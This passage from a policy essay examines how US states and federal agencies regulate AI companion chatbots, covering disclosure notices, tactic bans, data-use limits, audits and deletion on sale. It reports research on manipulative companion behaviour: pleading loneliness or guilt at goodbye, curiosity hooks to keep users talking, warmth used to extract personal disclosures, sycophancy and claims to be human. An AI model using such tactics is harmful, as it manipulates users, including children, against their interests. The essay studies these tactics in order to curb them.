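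Legislators have been most precise about tactics that keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, but research suggests they may have missed the most effective one. Washington, Oregon and Connecticut name distress, loneliness, guilt and similar appeals. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people stayed longest when the companion said it had one more thing to tell them, an appeal to curiosity that none of the three states lists. Washington and Connecticut also restrict statements designed to discourage breaks, which could cover this tactic, but Oregon's wording on goodbyes covers only guilt, sympathy and simulated distress. De Freitas told Karpas that regulators might want to define which tactics are acceptable when consumers can't perceive them.

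The definitions also leave out many chatbots. California's law excludes those used only for customer service, and Oregon's excludes software that operates only for purposes such as financial services or productivity. Gluck thinks California's and Washington's definitions may include general assistants, while Oregon's is narrower. The difference matters because most of the personal data that Karnam and colleagues found in ChatGPT logs came from people using it as an advisor or assistant.

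### Why "this is an AI" does little

State lawmakers have introduced hundreds of bills on chatbot safety in two years, and according to Karpas, most of the bills focus on transparency or reminders that the user isn't talking to a human. Michal Luria, who worked on the Center for Democracy and Technology's taxonomy, told her that almost all users already know this, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. Karpas compares companions to the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996 with a digital creature that died if neglected. Children and adults knew it wasn't alive and became attached to it anyway.

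In the hypothetical budgeting experiment, the friendlier assistant drew an average of 3.4 extra true facts from each person. If 2% of users thought it was human, and that belief explained everything extra they disclosed, a notice that corrected the mistake every time would reduce the extra disclosure by only 0.07 facts per person, or about 2%.

The reminder could even reassure some people. One user Chiu and Foote interviewed liked confiding in a companion because a bot wouldn't judge. In Tomaino's experiments, people argued back less when they believed they were talking to an AI.

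A reminder every three hours is also poorly timed. Character.AI's customers typically spent two hours a day on the platform, so many would never see one. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus objects that chatbots refer to themselves in the first person throughout a conversation, which a notice every three hours can't counter. Pincus calls first-person language the most powerful manipulative technique of all. The evidence doesn't go that far, but a notice does have to compete with every sentence the companion produces.

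Notices that a chatbot is an AI still protect the minority who are confused, such as a child or someone with dementia who believes a character's claim to be human. They cost little, and American courts accept requirements to state plain facts more readily than restrictions on what someone may say. Stopping the chatbot from contradicting the notice, as Washington and Connecticut require, is probably more useful than repeating it.

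A better notice would tell users something they don't know. People who know that a companion is software may not know that employees can read the conversation or that the company can use it for advertising. A law could require the app to show an accurate, fixed answer whenever a user asks who will see what they write, the question consumer groups put to therapist characters. A regulator could check compliance by asking the same question. Whether people would then disclose less is unknown. Labels hardly changed what people bought in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, but the barking dog in *AI Watchdog* made people less likely to follow manipulative recommendations, perhaps because it interrupted them just as they were being influenced.

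### Banning named tactics

If a law bans a particular tactic, the regulator doesn't have to prove how much it changed anyone's behaviour. For example, if a companion is forbidden to plead loneliness when a child says goodbye, the message itself is most of the evidence. The regulator may still need a detector to measure how often this happens, because Washington, Oregon and Connecticut require only reasonable or standard measures.

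The list is hard to write. Companies can get around a precise list by switching to a tactic that isn't on it, as the curiosity message shows, but if the list is broad, nobody can be sure what it forbids. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Connecticut doesn't define "inappropriate emotional dependence", so companies have to work out where ordinary support ends. New York bans "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either, and the DarkBench judges often disagreed with human annotators about sycophancy. New York's attorney general can write regulations to clarify the law, but can also use them to ban more features.

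Bans on what a chatbot says also invite First Amendment challenges. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that language models deserve the same protection as video games and social media, citing two Supreme Court decisions. The article addresses a federal proposal, but its argument applies at least as well to New York's ban on outputs framed as a chatbot's personal opinions. One of the decisions, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, so a law can still fail even if it aims to protect children. A state could reply that a game doesn't adapt to what a particular child has confided, but courts have yet to settle whether that difference matters.

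New York's law also shows how a ban can make a chatbot less useful. Without an age check, a chatbot could not play any human character, whether a jealous boyfriend or Abraham Lincoln giving a history lesson. It also could not use anything a minor said about her health in an earlier session. That stops a companion from exploiting a breakup she mentioned last week, but if she said on Monday that she had stopped eating, the chatbot could not use that on Tuesday. The new law leaves the state's existing suicide protocol in place, which may help in an emergency, though it is unclear how the two rules would work together.

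Technology and business groups opposed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Alex Bores, its sponsor in the Assembly, defended it by pointing to Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he killed himself because of his interactions with ChatGPT. A risk that serious may seem to justify making a homework helper less charming. That argument is much weaker for a rule about questions that only reveal where someone works.

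The main objection to restricting these tactics for adults is paternalism. Zweifel-Keegan writes that chatbot bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness" and define a healthy relationship with a machine. A widower who wants his AI companion to say it missed him has decided for himself what kind of relationship he wants. Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by restricting the tactics only for minors. That is a sensible place to begin, but it lets a company give a user every feature the law treats as unsafe for minors once it has checked that she is an adult.

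The age check creates its own privacy problem. New York requires companies to offer more than one method, and LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that at least one must not rely on government identification. Companies must delete the information immediately after the check. Even so, an adult may have to give more personal information to get a warmer companion.

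### Limiting what companies do with the answers

Utah's approach limits how companies use what people tell a mental health chatbot. The chatbot may ask how someone is sleeping, but the company can't use the answer to sell them sleeping aids. This gives companies less reason to pry without restricting the conversation. It also protects what people volunteer, which a ban on elicitation would not. Regulators can enforce the rule by examining only what the company did with the data. They don't have to measure elicitation, and courts don't have to decide whether a question was kind or manipulative.

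If Utah's limits applied to all companions and assistants, they would stop the kind of advertising Meta introduced in December 2025. They would not stop a company from training on conversations or keeping them indefinitely. China's draft is stricter about training but allows it with separate consent, and many people agree to such requests without reading them.

New York's limit on reuse applies to features that use old personal information "during" an interaction with the chatbot. A company could therefore argue that, after a conversation ends, it may still use what the girl said to train a model or sell an advertising profile, even if the chatbot can't use that information in later conversations with her.

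Data limits can also make a companion worse or more expensive. Users value its memory, and advertising can pay for a free service that some of them couldn't otherwise afford. A rule could allow memory that serves the user but forbid companies to sell the data or use it for advertising or training unless the user has a real choice. That would preserve most of the benefit, although companies would have to replace the income. Such limits may also face a speech challenge, because the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's restrictions on pharmacy records. They are probably still easier to defend than a ban on sympathetic questions.

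The greatest weakness of data limits is that they depend on companies obeying the law. A rule on reuse won't stop a fraudster who builds a chatbot to collect people's secrets, or a thief who breaks into a lawful company's database. Limits on how much data companies collect and how long they keep it would reduce the danger from break-ins, but a companion's stated purpose can justify collecting almost anything.

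### A duty of loyalty, and audits

Doctors and lawyers may not use a client's confidences against the client. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a similar duty of loyalty for companies that people trust with personal data, which would forbid them from designing products or using data against those people's interests. Such a duty could cover a wrong guess that prompts the user to correct it, or a harmless question repeated every evening for a year, both of which most lists of banned practices leave out. It would also protect adults without banning specific wording.

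It can be unclear what a duty of loyalty requires. Ruth's interests might include both talking about her treatment and keeping it out of a database, and a judge would have to decide which mattered more. Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected to the related idea of "information fiduciaries" because a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who profit from the conduct that the new duty would forbid. Legislators could make the duty to users take priority, but courts would still need evidence of how a design affects people. If a company had tested a warmer persona and found that users disclosed more facts that weren't needed for their requests, that would be strong evidence of disloyalty. Without such measurements, a judge would have only competing opinions about the effects of warmth.

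Audits depend even more on measurement. In September 2026, California's governor signed a law that requires chatbot developers to publish annual assessments of risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Levy adds that developers must show how they tried to eliminate the risks. Auditors can examine logs and internal tests that outside researchers seldom see, so audits are the most promising way to get evidence about real products.

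But an auditor checking legal compliance will look for what the law mentions. A child-safety assessment could cover suicide and sexual content thoroughly without measuring how much a chatbot gets children to disclose. Even if it did measure this, a company could choose a baseline chatbot nearly as intrusive as its product and report only a small difference. Legislators would have to specify the comparison as well as the audit. The expense would also burden a small company more than OpenAI, and could leave the market to the companies that already hold the most conversations.

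### Deletion when a company is sold

California's SB 243 and the laws of Washington, Oregon and Connecticut have no rule on what happens to users' conversations when a company sells its companion. New York's 2026 law lets a court order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, but only as a penalty for breaking the law, and a sale can be lawful. Users who trusted one company may then find, as Character.AI's users did, that another company is about to own what they disclosed.

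Requiring the seller to delete conversations before the sale would be simple, and nobody would need to show that the chatbot elicited anything. But it would hurt the users who most value their companion's memory, and it could reduce what a bankrupt company pays its creditors, who may include families suing it over a child's death.

A gentler rule would make deletion the default and ask each user to choose the next time they opened the app. Those who wanted to keep their companion could take its memory with them. After a few months, the seller would delete the conversations of everyone who hadn't returned, and the buyer would never receive them. Someone would have to run the old database in the meantime, which a bankrupt company may struggle to afford. The rule also wouldn't remove anything the models had already learned from those conversations.

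### The federal government and the states

President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and an executive order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that the challenges would rest on interstate commerce and the First Amendment. The order also threatened to withhold federal funding from states with onerous rules. It can't override state law the way an act of Congress could, so companies still have to comply with a state's law unless a court blocks it.

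The FTC added another argument in July 2026, when it proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the agency believes consumers reasonably expect chatbots to aim for truthful answers. A company that secretly steers its chatbot towards another goal may therefore deceive consumers, even if it does this to comply with a state law. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes this as a warning about laws in Colorado and other states.

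The FTC's example was Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, and the agency's reasoning fits companion laws badly. Stopping a chatbot from claiming to be human makes its answers more accurate, and stopping it from pleading with someone to stay doesn't distort any fact. New York's ban on personal opinions is a more plausible target for that reasoning, but the FTC suggested that companies could avoid liability by clearly disclosing that their chatbots have objectives other than accuracy. Techdirt objects that the FTC's proposal doesn't identify any deceived consumer, and that the steering it condemns is what the Supreme Court calls editing.

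The FTC's theory could even help users of AI companions. If people can reasonably expect a chatbot to tell the truth, they can reasonably believe its promise that nobody else will read their messages. That would strengthen a deception case against a company whose chatbot made that promise falsely.

Laws that protect children are also politically safer than others. Trump's order called for a federal law that would replace many state rules on AI but leave child-safety protections in place. Nearly all the experiments on elicitation have been on adults, but a state that extended its ban on manipulative tactics to adults would lose the proposed exemption.
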